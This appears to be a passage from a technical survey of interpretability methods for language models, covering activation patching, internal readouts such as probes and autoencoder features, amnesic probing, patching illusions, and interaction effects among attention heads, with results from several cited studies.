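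Unlike the output metrics, a score based on similarity to a reference state would count it as a partial failure if the model represented "error" in a different but equally usable form. The method also can't be applied to rare words and names that the tokenizer always splits, because they have no intact state to compare with, even though detokenization arguably matters most for these words.

### The strength of a learned feature

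A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an internal state as a sum of a few active features, each with its own direction. The strength of one feature can serve as the metric, as in Mueller's experiment on numbered lists. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used this approach to look for the attention heads that drive features for spatial relations, such as "on top of", in models that answer questions about images.

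For a feature with direction $v_f$, they measured

$$\sum_t h_t \cdot v_f$$

where $h_t$ is the residual stream at text position $t$ and the sum covers the text after the image. This is a linear probe with $b = 0$, added up over several positions. In the corrupted run, they replaced every image token's embedding with an average taken over 256 examples. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each head contributed to the change, and averaged the results over the 100 examples that activated the feature most.

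They avoided using the feature's activation itself because the autoencoder sets weak features to exactly zero, which leaves no gradient for attribution patching. The sum above always has a gradient, but it can change while the feature stays off, so a head that changes the sum hasn't necessarily activated the feature.

A small group of heads scored much higher than the rest, and the top heads were largely the same whether Batra and colleagues took the gradient in the clean or the corrupted run. Head 1 in layer 13 recurred across questions about "on top of" and attended to the relevant parts of the image, which low-scoring heads generally didn't do. The scores also peaked in the middle layers, but this partly reflects where the features are, because components after a feature can't affect it.

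It's best to treat these heads as candidates, because their scores are gradient estimates. When Sun and colleagues checked gradient estimates of an internal metric against exact interventions, only about two-thirds of the top 20 heads matched. They swapped weights instead of activations, so the rate could be different here. Batra and colleagues also took absolute values before averaging, so a head that suppresses a feature can rank as highly as one that strengthens it. The evidence that the features themselves matter is stronger, since removing their directions lowered accuracy on spatial questions by an average of 10 to 15 percentage points but barely changed it on general visual questions.

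### When the two kinds of metric agree

An internal metric is more trouble than an output metric, so it's worth knowing when the two will give the same answer. Suppose that patches affect the output $y$ only through the internal score $m$, and that the relationship is a straight line:

$$y = \alpha m + \beta$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ cancel in the formula for recovery, so every patch has the same recovery on both metrics. If $y$ increases nonlinearly with $m$, the recoveries differ, but the components still rank in the same order on a single pair of prompts.

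The invented model satisfies this condition if the altered prompt removes only the price, so a probe for the price gives no information beyond the output metric. If the altered prompt also removes the instruction, denoising the price component changes the probe's reading but not the output metric. The metrics can also disagree when a component has another route to the output, or when the next step responds only above a threshold.

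Sun and colleagues compared the two kinds of metric in open-ended generation. They used pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. They gave both models the same prompt and copied either the activation or the weights of one component from the trained model into the base model. The instructions imposed rules on the whole response, such as writing everything in capital letters or using no commas, so a single token can't show whether the model is following them.

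Their main metric was internal. For each rule, they averaged the difference between the trained model's states with and without the instruction to get a direction. They then measured how similar the patched base model's state was to this direction, and calculated recovery with the base model as the corrupted run and the trained model as the clean one. To choose the layer, they added each layer's direction to the base model and checked how much better it obeyed the rule. This test is a better basis for a readout than a probe's accuracy alone, because the direction had to change behaviour. It also limited the study to six rules, since the benchmark's other rules didn't produce a strong enough direction.

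For components after this layer, Sun and colleagues tried two metrics: similarity to a direction extracted at the final layer, and the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the trained and patched models. They report that both gave qualitatively similar patterns of important components. They used KL divergence for their main results because the later components act most directly on the output.

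This is good evidence against assuming that an internal metric will find different components. A researcher studying the last stage of a mechanism could probably use KL divergence and avoid constructing a direction. But the result is weak evidence about readouts in the middle of a network, because only normalisation and the conversion to logits come after the final layer, so both metrics measured almost the same thing. Sun and colleagues used only the internal metric to find the components before their chosen middle-to-late layer, where other corrupted steps could make the two metrics give different results.

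The results depended more clearly on what Sun and colleagues copied than on which metric they used. With the internal metric held fixed, copying activations mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights picked out more neurons in the early layers. The two lists had limited overlap. The researchers suggest that the early neurons create the signal for following the instruction and the middle heads gather and route it. As in other denoising experiments, a head's copied activation already includes the effects of earlier components, and an internal metric doesn't separate those effects from the head's own contribution.

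An internal metric may help with the early neurons. When Sun and colleagues removed them in order of importance, obedience to the capital-letters rule could collapse abruptly after a relatively small number, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Before the collapse, a metric based on obedience would give most of these neurons a score near zero. An internal score could fall gradually over the same range and show what each neuron contributes. This would have to be demonstrated, because the internal signal might also collapse abruptly.

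## Tests of whether the model uses the internal signal

The main objection to internal readouts is that a probe can read information the model never uses. Suppose a currency symbol leaves a trace in the residual stream that no later component reads. A probe for prices could learn to rely on that trace, and a patch that altered it would then change the probe's score without affecting how the model detects prices.

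### Control tasks and amnesic probing

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by training probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and then training the same kinds of probe on a control task with random labels. Each word keeps the same random label wherever it appears, so "dog" might always count as an adverb, and a probe can only predict the labels by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in accuracy between the two tasks selectivity.

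| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network's high score on real labels is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network does almost as well on meaningless labels. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4).

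*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label.

Even a highly selective probe only shows that the information is in the model's states. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether the model uses the information by removing it and measuring how the model's predictions change. The method trains a linear probe, deletes the directions it relies on, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label. As a control, it deletes the same number of random directions.

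They applied this to BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Deleted property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
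| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could detect where phrases start, but deleting this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in earlier layers. Part of speech clearly matters to the predictions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because BERT's states have only 768 dimensions and deleting 738 random ones did almost as much damage as deleting the grammatical information. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the deletion hurt predictions, although six is a small sample.

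### Why deleting one direction isn't enough

Researchers often use a simpler version of this test and delete only the direction that a single probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this usually leaves the information in place. For example, if a state stores the same bit twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second. The model's accuracy collapses if the model reads the first coordinate and stays the same if it reads the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs $y$.

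Jiang tested small sequence models, including transformers, on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Deleting directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues did, removed 78% to 98% of the models' advantage over chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9%. On two of the tasks, deleting only one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, which made the information look unimportant.

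The deletion was often incomplete, because Jiang stopped at 100 directions. It also targets only information that a linear probe can read. In one training run, a new probe did no better than chance after the deletion, but the model solved the task as well as before.

Choosing the layer for a readout by probe accuracy alone could put the readout too late. In a version of Pythia 160M trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, the probe was most accurate in layer 11, at 98.8%. Deleting the probe's direction did the most damage in layer 7, where accuracy fell by 30 percentage points on average. This doesn't prove that the model uses the information in layer 7, since deleting one direction is a poor test of that.

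### Four kinds of evidence about a component

Claims about what a component does often combine several tests. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence:

- **Necessity:** setting the component's output to zero damages the behaviour.
- **Decodability:** a linear probe can read information about the task from the component's output.
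- **Repair in the same prompt:** restoring the component's own clean output undoes the damage.
- **Transfer to another prompt:** copying the component's output into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model carry out the original one.

Quirke studied attention heads in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and times. For each model and type of question, Quirke looked for five heads whose removal hurt performance on that type more than on the others. Probes could identify the type of question from these heads' outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy.

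A head's output can carry much more than the requested computation, so the transfer test needs matched controls. In the same-computation control, the source and target prompts specify the same computation in different words. In the same-answer control, the two prompts have the same answer but specify different computations. Quirke also used random changes of matching size, and copied a prompt's own states back into it to check that patching itself didn't disturb the model.

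The questions that asked Qwen to add and subtract times initially looked promising. Removing the five heads lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, making that answer about 6.5 times less likely. The largest loss on any other type of question was 0.486 nats. For the leading head, restoring its states at the prompt's positions reversed 82% of the damage, while restoring them at the answer's positions reversed 6%. The head therefore seems to matter while the model processes the question.

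Quirke then copied this head's states from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, but it rose by 1.338 nats in the same-computation control. Other candidate answers, including impossible ones, also became more likely. The patch had moved general information about the source prompt, but the output metric alone would have made it look as if the patch had transferred the instruction to add.

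Other heads with strong evidence of the first three kinds had almost no effect or the wrong effect when Quirke moved their states to another prompt.

| Model and question type | Head | Damage repaired at the prompt's positions | Change in source answer's log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | Layer 0, head 0 | 82% | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, properties of numbers | Layer 0, head 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
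| Llama, comparisons | Layer 8, head 11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 102% | +0.001 |

Despite these results, the models may use the information in these heads. In the transfer test, the unpatched components still process the target prompt's own instruction. Patching one head may not be enough to override their effect, even if that head normally helps transmit the instruction.

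Quirke found that adding a function vector, a direction extracted from worked examples of a task, raised Qwen's success rate on comparisons from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. It had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Quirke also trained a tiny transformer on addition and subtraction. Adding a direction to this model overrode the instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random direction, but only in the one training run out of three that had formed a strong, compact signal.

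Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions of each type. The main results lack a complete set of confidence intervals and cover selected attention heads but not MLP layers. In a further test on two-step arithmetic in Qwen, a readable direction for the operation never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials each way. The equivalent test in Llama failed for technical reasons. Quirke therefore concludes that the four kinds of evidence can disagree, but doesn't rule out that some component carries a transferable instruction.

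### Signals that researchers can read but can't use to correct the answer

A readable signal may also not provide a way to change the model's behaviour. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical cases, of which 144 needed urgent attention. The model recognised only 65 of these, but a linear probe on layer 23 ranked an urgent case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. The researchers then tried several ways to correct the 79 misses without losing the 65 correct detections.

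| Intervention in Qwen | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 20 hazard-related features to higher values | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching along a correction direction in layer 22 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Steering in layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering in layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Steering at strength 1 corrected five misses with the learned direction and seven with a random one. Strong steering helped but left 76% of the misses uncorrected.

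This is good evidence that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee a useful intervention, but weaker evidence that the model contains the right answer and fails to act on it. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient messages. A probe that detected only where a case came from would rank an urgent case above a harmless one about 83% of the time, counting ties as half.

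The interventions also didn't target quite the same signal as the probe. The probe used an average over the whole prompt to separate urgent cases from harmless ones, whereas the steering direction separated detected urgent cases from missed ones, and the researchers added it only at the last position. The steering direction's cosine similarity with the direction for urgency was 0.50. The result for the features is hard to interpret because the sparse autoencoder averaged 1,455 active features per token, which isn't very sparse.

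### Directions that steer the model although researchers can't read the answer

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found the opposite pattern with function vectors. Nadaf tested whether these vectors could make six models perform 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf read the models' internal states with the logit lens, which takes a state from an earlier layer and converts it to logits using the model's final conversion step. This shows which tokens the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.

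Nadaf expected to find tasks where the lens could read the answer but steering failed. This happened in only 3 of the 72 model-task combinations. In 10 others, steering worked although the lens couldn't read the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a function vector in layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time. Without steering, the lens placed the right capital among the top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time in any layer. With steering, this maximum rose to only 7.8%.

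One explanation is that the vector encodes an instruction, such as "name the capital", which later layers carry out. The lens would miss this instruction because it is used to detect only the capital itself. The scoring may also explain part of the gap. A steered answer counts as correct if the right word appears anywhere in the first five generated tokens, whereas the lens is scored at a single position.

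The choice of readout matters, because a small neural network found the answer in 5 of the 10 cases that the lens had missed. Nadaf checked this network with control tasks. On questions about the colours of objects, the network placed the right colour among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time in every model. But a control network trained on shuffled labels scored 88% to 99%, because there are so few common colours that guessing them works well. The first network's high score therefore wasn't evidence that the model's states contained the object's colour.

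### Patches that work through an inactive route

A patch can also change the answer in the expected way without using the model's normal mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows this for patches that copy only one direction of an internal state, and calls the result an interpretability illusion.

Their toy network takes a number $x$ and stores it in three hidden units:

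$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with $x$ but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third normally carries $x$ to the output.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on $x = 1$ and patches in information from a run on $x = 5$. Patching either of the first two units alone leaves the output at 1. If the researcher instead copies the sum of these two units, which is 5, and leaves their difference at 1, the hidden state becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This patch works by activating the second unit, which the network never uses, even though it seems to have found where the network carries $x$.

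Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They trained directions to carry the position of the repeated name and measured how much patching each direction reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Place | Patching the direction | Without the part that later components can't read | Patching the whole state |
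|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the direction's effect depended on a part of it that can't affect the output by itself. Copying the MLP's whole state even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. So did another direction, which the researchers found with an internal readout by calculating which change in the residual stream would most affect where the Name Movers attend. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 111.5%, or by 106.5% without the part that the Name Movers can't read.

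In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They also show that a correct explanation can fail the check for an illusion. In the toy network, copying the third unit is clearly right and gives an output of 5. But part of this unit's direction has no effect on the output. Removing that part before patching lowers the output to 1.8, so the correct direction fails the check.

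Wu and colleagues also question whether Makelov and colleagues had found anything with the MLP direction. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but flipped only 4.2% of the answers. They point out that lowering the probability of one of two answers from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference but leaves the model's choice unchanged. In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this can yield a direction that simply produces the answer from the source prompt, and they say researchers should train on many examples and test on others.

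The disagreement is mostly about interpretation. Wu and colleagues got results similar to the original paper's on the indirect object task. Patching a direction in the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers, while patching one in the MLP flipped about 4%. The toy example shows that a large drop after removing the inactive part isn't proof of an illusion. But it doesn't explain why copying the MLP's whole state failed to move GPT-2 towards the other name. That failure is still good evidence that this MLP doesn't normally carry the signal.

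### Patches that push states outside their normal range

In the toy network, the patch gave the second unit a value that no input could produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that this is a common problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's normal states all lie within a circle of radius 1, including $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Copying the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle. They tested three common methods: adding an average difference between states, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and patching learned directions. All three produced states measurably different from the models' normal ones.

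The difference is harmless for many purposes if the later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues also constructed a case where it matters. A small network labels an input A if any of three units is active. Normal A inputs activate only the first or second unit, and normal B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between A and B states to the states of two B inputs changes both labels to A, as intended. For one of them, the label changes only because the third unit becomes active, which no normal input causes. The output seems to confirm the researcher's explanation even though the network produced it by a different mechanism.

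A patch can also have no apparent effect on one set of prompts but change the answer on another. In an extended version of the same network, the patched state leads to a third label, C, in contexts that would not normally produce it.

Internal readouts have this problem too. A probe is trained on normal states, so its score may become unreliable when a patch moves the state outside their range.

Grant and colleagues trained patches to keep the model's states close to normal ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this made the patched states more normal without making the patches less accurate. In synthetic tests, it also helped the patches work on new classes. But there is no general way to tell whether an unusual state is harmful, and even a small deviation can activate a route the model does not normally use. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched states depart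 from normal ones and testing each patch in several contexts.

### Safeguards for internal readouts

The most useful controls test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls, so they weren't relying on position alone. A similar control for a price detector could compare prices with other numbers, to check whether the probe has only learned to recognise digits.

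The patch needs matched controls too. If copying a state from a prompt with a price raises the probe's score, the researcher should also try a source prompt with similar wording but no price. A random change of the same size shows how much the score moves when the patch carries no relevant information.

Using several readouts helps if they can fail in different ways. Two probes trained on the same examples may rely on the same shortcut, so their agreement is weak evidence. An attention weight or a probe trained on different text is a better check. The probe and the intervention must also use the same internal state. Jiang warns that some software returns the last layer's state after normalisation, while an intervention changes it before normalisation.

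The most direct test is to change the model's internal state and check whether its behaviour changes as the readout predicts. In the invented model, changing the state along the price probe's direction should raise the logit of "flag" relative to "pass" when the prompt contains the instruction to flag prices, and have little effect otherwise. A change of the same size in a random direction should have little effect with or without the instruction. If the probe's score rises but the answer doesn't change even with the instruction present, the model may not use what the probe reads, or may already have used it in an earlier layer. Repeating the test in earlier layers can help distinguish these explanations.

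## Mathematical results on effects that depend on other components

Some patching mistakes come from missing runs, and a new metric doesn't fix them because it only changes what a researcher measures in each patched run. If a component's effect depends on the state of other components, one patch measures that effect for only one of those states.

### Four runs and three effects

Vaidyanathan and colleagues analyse this dependence by comparing four runs, one for each combination of a clean or corrupted component M and a clean or corrupted bypass. The bypass is everything that reaches later layers without passing through M. Every component in a transformer has one, because the residual stream carries earlier information past the component.

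| Run | State of M | State of the bypass | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | $Y_{11}$ |
| Denoising M | clean | corrupted | $Y_{10}$ |
| Noising M | corrupted | clean | $Y_{01}$ |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | $Y_{00}$ |

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE):

$$\text{PIE} = Y_{10} - Y_{00}, \qquad \text{NIE} = Y_{11} - Y_{01}$$

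Both are the change in the metric when M goes from corrupted to clean, but the bypass is corrupted in the first and clean in the second. The difference between them is the interaction effect (INT):

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

The names vary between authors. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, used that name for what is here the PIE.

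In the invented model that flags prices, denoising D gave 0 and noising it gave 4, so its INT is 4. If either of two components could produce the answer alone, denoising one would give 4 and noising it would give 0, so its INT would be −4. A positive INT means M matters more when the rest of the model is clean, and a negative INT means it matters less.

The Name Mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small has a large negative INT. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts, in which the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names. Denoising 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575 on average, more than any other head. Noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294:

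$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT} = 2.575 - 2.281 = 0.294$$

Neither number measures the head's true importance. The PIE is "pure" because only M carries clean information, but it measures M's effect in a model where everything else is corrupted. The full gap between the clean and corrupted runs is the sum of the PIE, the effect of the bypass alone, and INT. INT arises only when M and its bypass change together, so it can't be attributed to M alone.

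The difference matters when a researcher describes a patched circuit as the mechanism behind a behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that if changing a set of components shifts the output, this shows that the change is sufficient, but not that the set is necessary or unique. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compares the two directions in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On five prompts, the recovery from patching in a circuit's clean states differed from the effect of setting the same circuit to zero by 0.224 to 0.852. Some of this gap may come from using zeros instead of corrupted states.

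### Interaction as curvature

Everything after M can be treated as one function $\Psi$, which takes the residual stream at the point where M writes and returns the metric. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between M's clean and corrupted outputs, and $\delta_B$ the same difference for its bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H} \, \delta_B$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$ (its Hessian), averaged over the states between the four runs. It measures how much the slope of the metric in one direction changes as the stream moves in another. In the invented model $y = 4dg$, the slope with respect to $d$ is $4g$, which rises from 0 to 4 as $g$ goes from 0 to 1. This gives the INT of 4.

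INT is zero if M or its bypass doesn't change, or if their effects on the metric add up. The effects always add up when $\Psi$ is affine (a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant).

Because $\Psi$ includes the metric calculation, changing the metric can change INT. Suppose there are two possible tokens, the corrupted logit difference is −4, and M and its bypass each add 2.

| Metric | Corrupted | M clean | Bypass clean | Both clean | PIE | NIE | INT |
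|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.101 | 0.381 | 0.280 |

The interaction in the second row comes entirely from converting logits to probabilities, so using the logit difference removes it. But the INT of −2.281 for head 9.9 is already in logits and comes from the layers between the head and the output, which the choice of output metric does not change.

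The formula also explains why similar prompts give little interaction, since they make both $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ small. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved six heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted outputs, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

Most models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a transformer's weights, show almost no interaction between components. In 99 of 129 such models, INT was zero for every component and input pair, to within rounding error. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the components' effects usually add together. Researchers test circuit-finding methods on these models because the correct circuit is known, but a method that passes may still fail in a trained model with strong interactions.

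### Which heads each ranking misses

If INT were always small, noising and denoising would rank components in nearly the same order. The table shows the rank correlation between the two orders over all attention heads, where 1 means the orders are identical.

| Task | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
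| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The low rank correlations are a reason for caution, but they may exaggerate the practical disagreement. A rank correlation counts every head equally, so differences in order among many heads with negligible effects lower it as much as differences among the important ones.

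Important individual heads also change rank. These results are for GPT-2 small with unrelated names, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets.

| Head | Group | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
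| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Noising underrates heads that copy the answer. Four Backup Name Movers that behave like ordinary Name Movers fall from ranks 4–12 under denoising to ranks 15–128 under noising. Head 9.6 changes even more, from the second most helpful head under denoising to what looks like the third most harmful under noising.

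Denoising misses eight of the circuit's nine heads that identify which name to avoid (the Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads). Noising ranks all nine among its top 26 heads, but denoising ranks only head 5.5 that high. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads supplies a signal that the other heads can't use.

The top 26 heads by noising include 19 of the circuit's 26 heads, and the top 26 by denoising include 14. Both lists rank heads by signed score, which puts harmful heads at the bottom, so ranking by absolute value would recover some of the missing heads. The PIE also varies so much across prompts that its standard deviation is larger than its average for 22 of the 26 heads.

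Making the prompts more similar only partly solves the problem. When the corrupted prompt just swaps the two names, INT nearly disappears and the two rankings mostly agree. But noising then leaves all four Induction Heads out of the top 26, including 5.5, which it ranks second when the names are unrelated. A researcher could be reassured by the agreement even though both rankings miss the same heads.

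### Removing several heads together

Interactions also affect experiments that patch many heads at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 26 heads in the indirect object circuit with their corrupted values, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The larger intervention had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

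The explanation is that the 118 heads outside the circuit change roles. While the circuit is intact, replacing their outputs lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. After the circuit's outputs have been replaced, replacing theirs as well raises it by 1.08, so they had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. The difference, 1.44 − (−1.08) = 2.52, is the size of the interaction between the two groups:

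$$4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52 \approx 3.68$$

The small discrepancy is due to rounding. The same heads can therefore help or harm depending on the state of the circuit. This also complicates faithfulness scores, because computing them involves replacing everything outside a circuit.

Testing heads in pairs gives more detail than a single INT for each head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how one head's noising effect changed after they replaced another head's output. In all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition Head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token Head, each head mattered less without the other. This is what we would expect if the heads work in sequence, because replacing one leaves less for the other to do. The Negative Name Mover 10.7 also has a positive INT, but it relates differently to the S-Inhibition Heads. Replacing S-Inhibition Head 8.6 halved the harm that 10.7 does, from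 −1.25 to −0.62.

Pairwise tests also show that a head with negative INT does not necessarily take over when the Name Movers fail. Four Backup Name Movers behave like Name Movers and have negative INT, but three of them had almost the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were working. Head 10.2, whose INT is close to zero, did act as a backup, as its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Movers were not working.

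Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that testing heads one at a time in the intact model cannot find some backups. A fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation and gradient, and removing either one can have zero effect. The two can be distinguished only by removing the main component first. The paper's method therefore measures each head's effect with the Name Movers present and again with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows.

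This method ranked a documented backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. The metric mattered less than the extra runs. An unweighted distance between the logits still gave 90.5%, and a metric based on the two names gave 97.1%. However, the researcher has to know in advance which heads to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance.

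In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) question whether backups switch on at all. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half the effect, gradually weakened that signal, and measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the verdict. Most contributions changed linearly as the signal weakened, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights, which oppose the signal less as it weakens.

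Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in the indirect object circuit. This makes it plausible that much apparent compensation is opposition that disappears along with its target. They chose the 81 directions for their connection to words about truth, so the share of counterweights may not apply elsewhere. Either way, the components interact, because a contribution that changes linearly with another component's state still depends on that state.

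### Mechanisms that single-site patching can't tell apart

Single-site patching changes one component and recomputes everything after it. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask which mechanisms such patches can distinguish in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* In their main example, an early head A feeds a later head B, and each head's output is reduced to a single number.

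Suppose B normally outputs $b = 2a$, and the clean values are $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. Two candidate mechanisms predict the metric:

$$y_1 = a + b, \qquad y_2 = a + b + (a - 1)(b - 2a)$$

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Set A to 0 and let B recompute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 and hold B at 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

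No single-site patch on this prompt can distinguish the two mechanisms. Patching A makes B recompute to $2a$, so $b - 2a$ is zero. Patching B leaves A at 1, so $a - 1$ is zero. The extra term can be nonzero only when the researcher sets the outputs of both heads. B's output of 2 adds 2 to the metric under the first mechanism, whatever A's output is, but adds nothing under the second if A's output is 0.

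In this small example, denoising B in a run where $a = b = 0$ would also produce the deciding state. In a real model, the corrupted run changes many other components as well as A, so the result wouldn't show which of these components B depends on.

Kadu and colleagues calculated how much single-site patching leaves undetermined under three assumptions: each head's output is one number, later outputs change linearly with earlier ones, and the metric is a polynomial of degree three or less. With two heads, such a polynomial has 10 independent coefficients. Single-site patches can determine only 7 combinations of them, leaving 30.0% of the dimensions undetermined. With five heads, they can determine 16 out of 56, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

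These percentages apply to an idealised set of hypotheses and don't measure the share of mechanisms that patching misses in a real transformer. They also depend on how one head connects to the next. Only terms of degree five or more can stay hidden if the connection is a normalisation step, and no polynomial term can stay hidden if it is a softmax or a gate.

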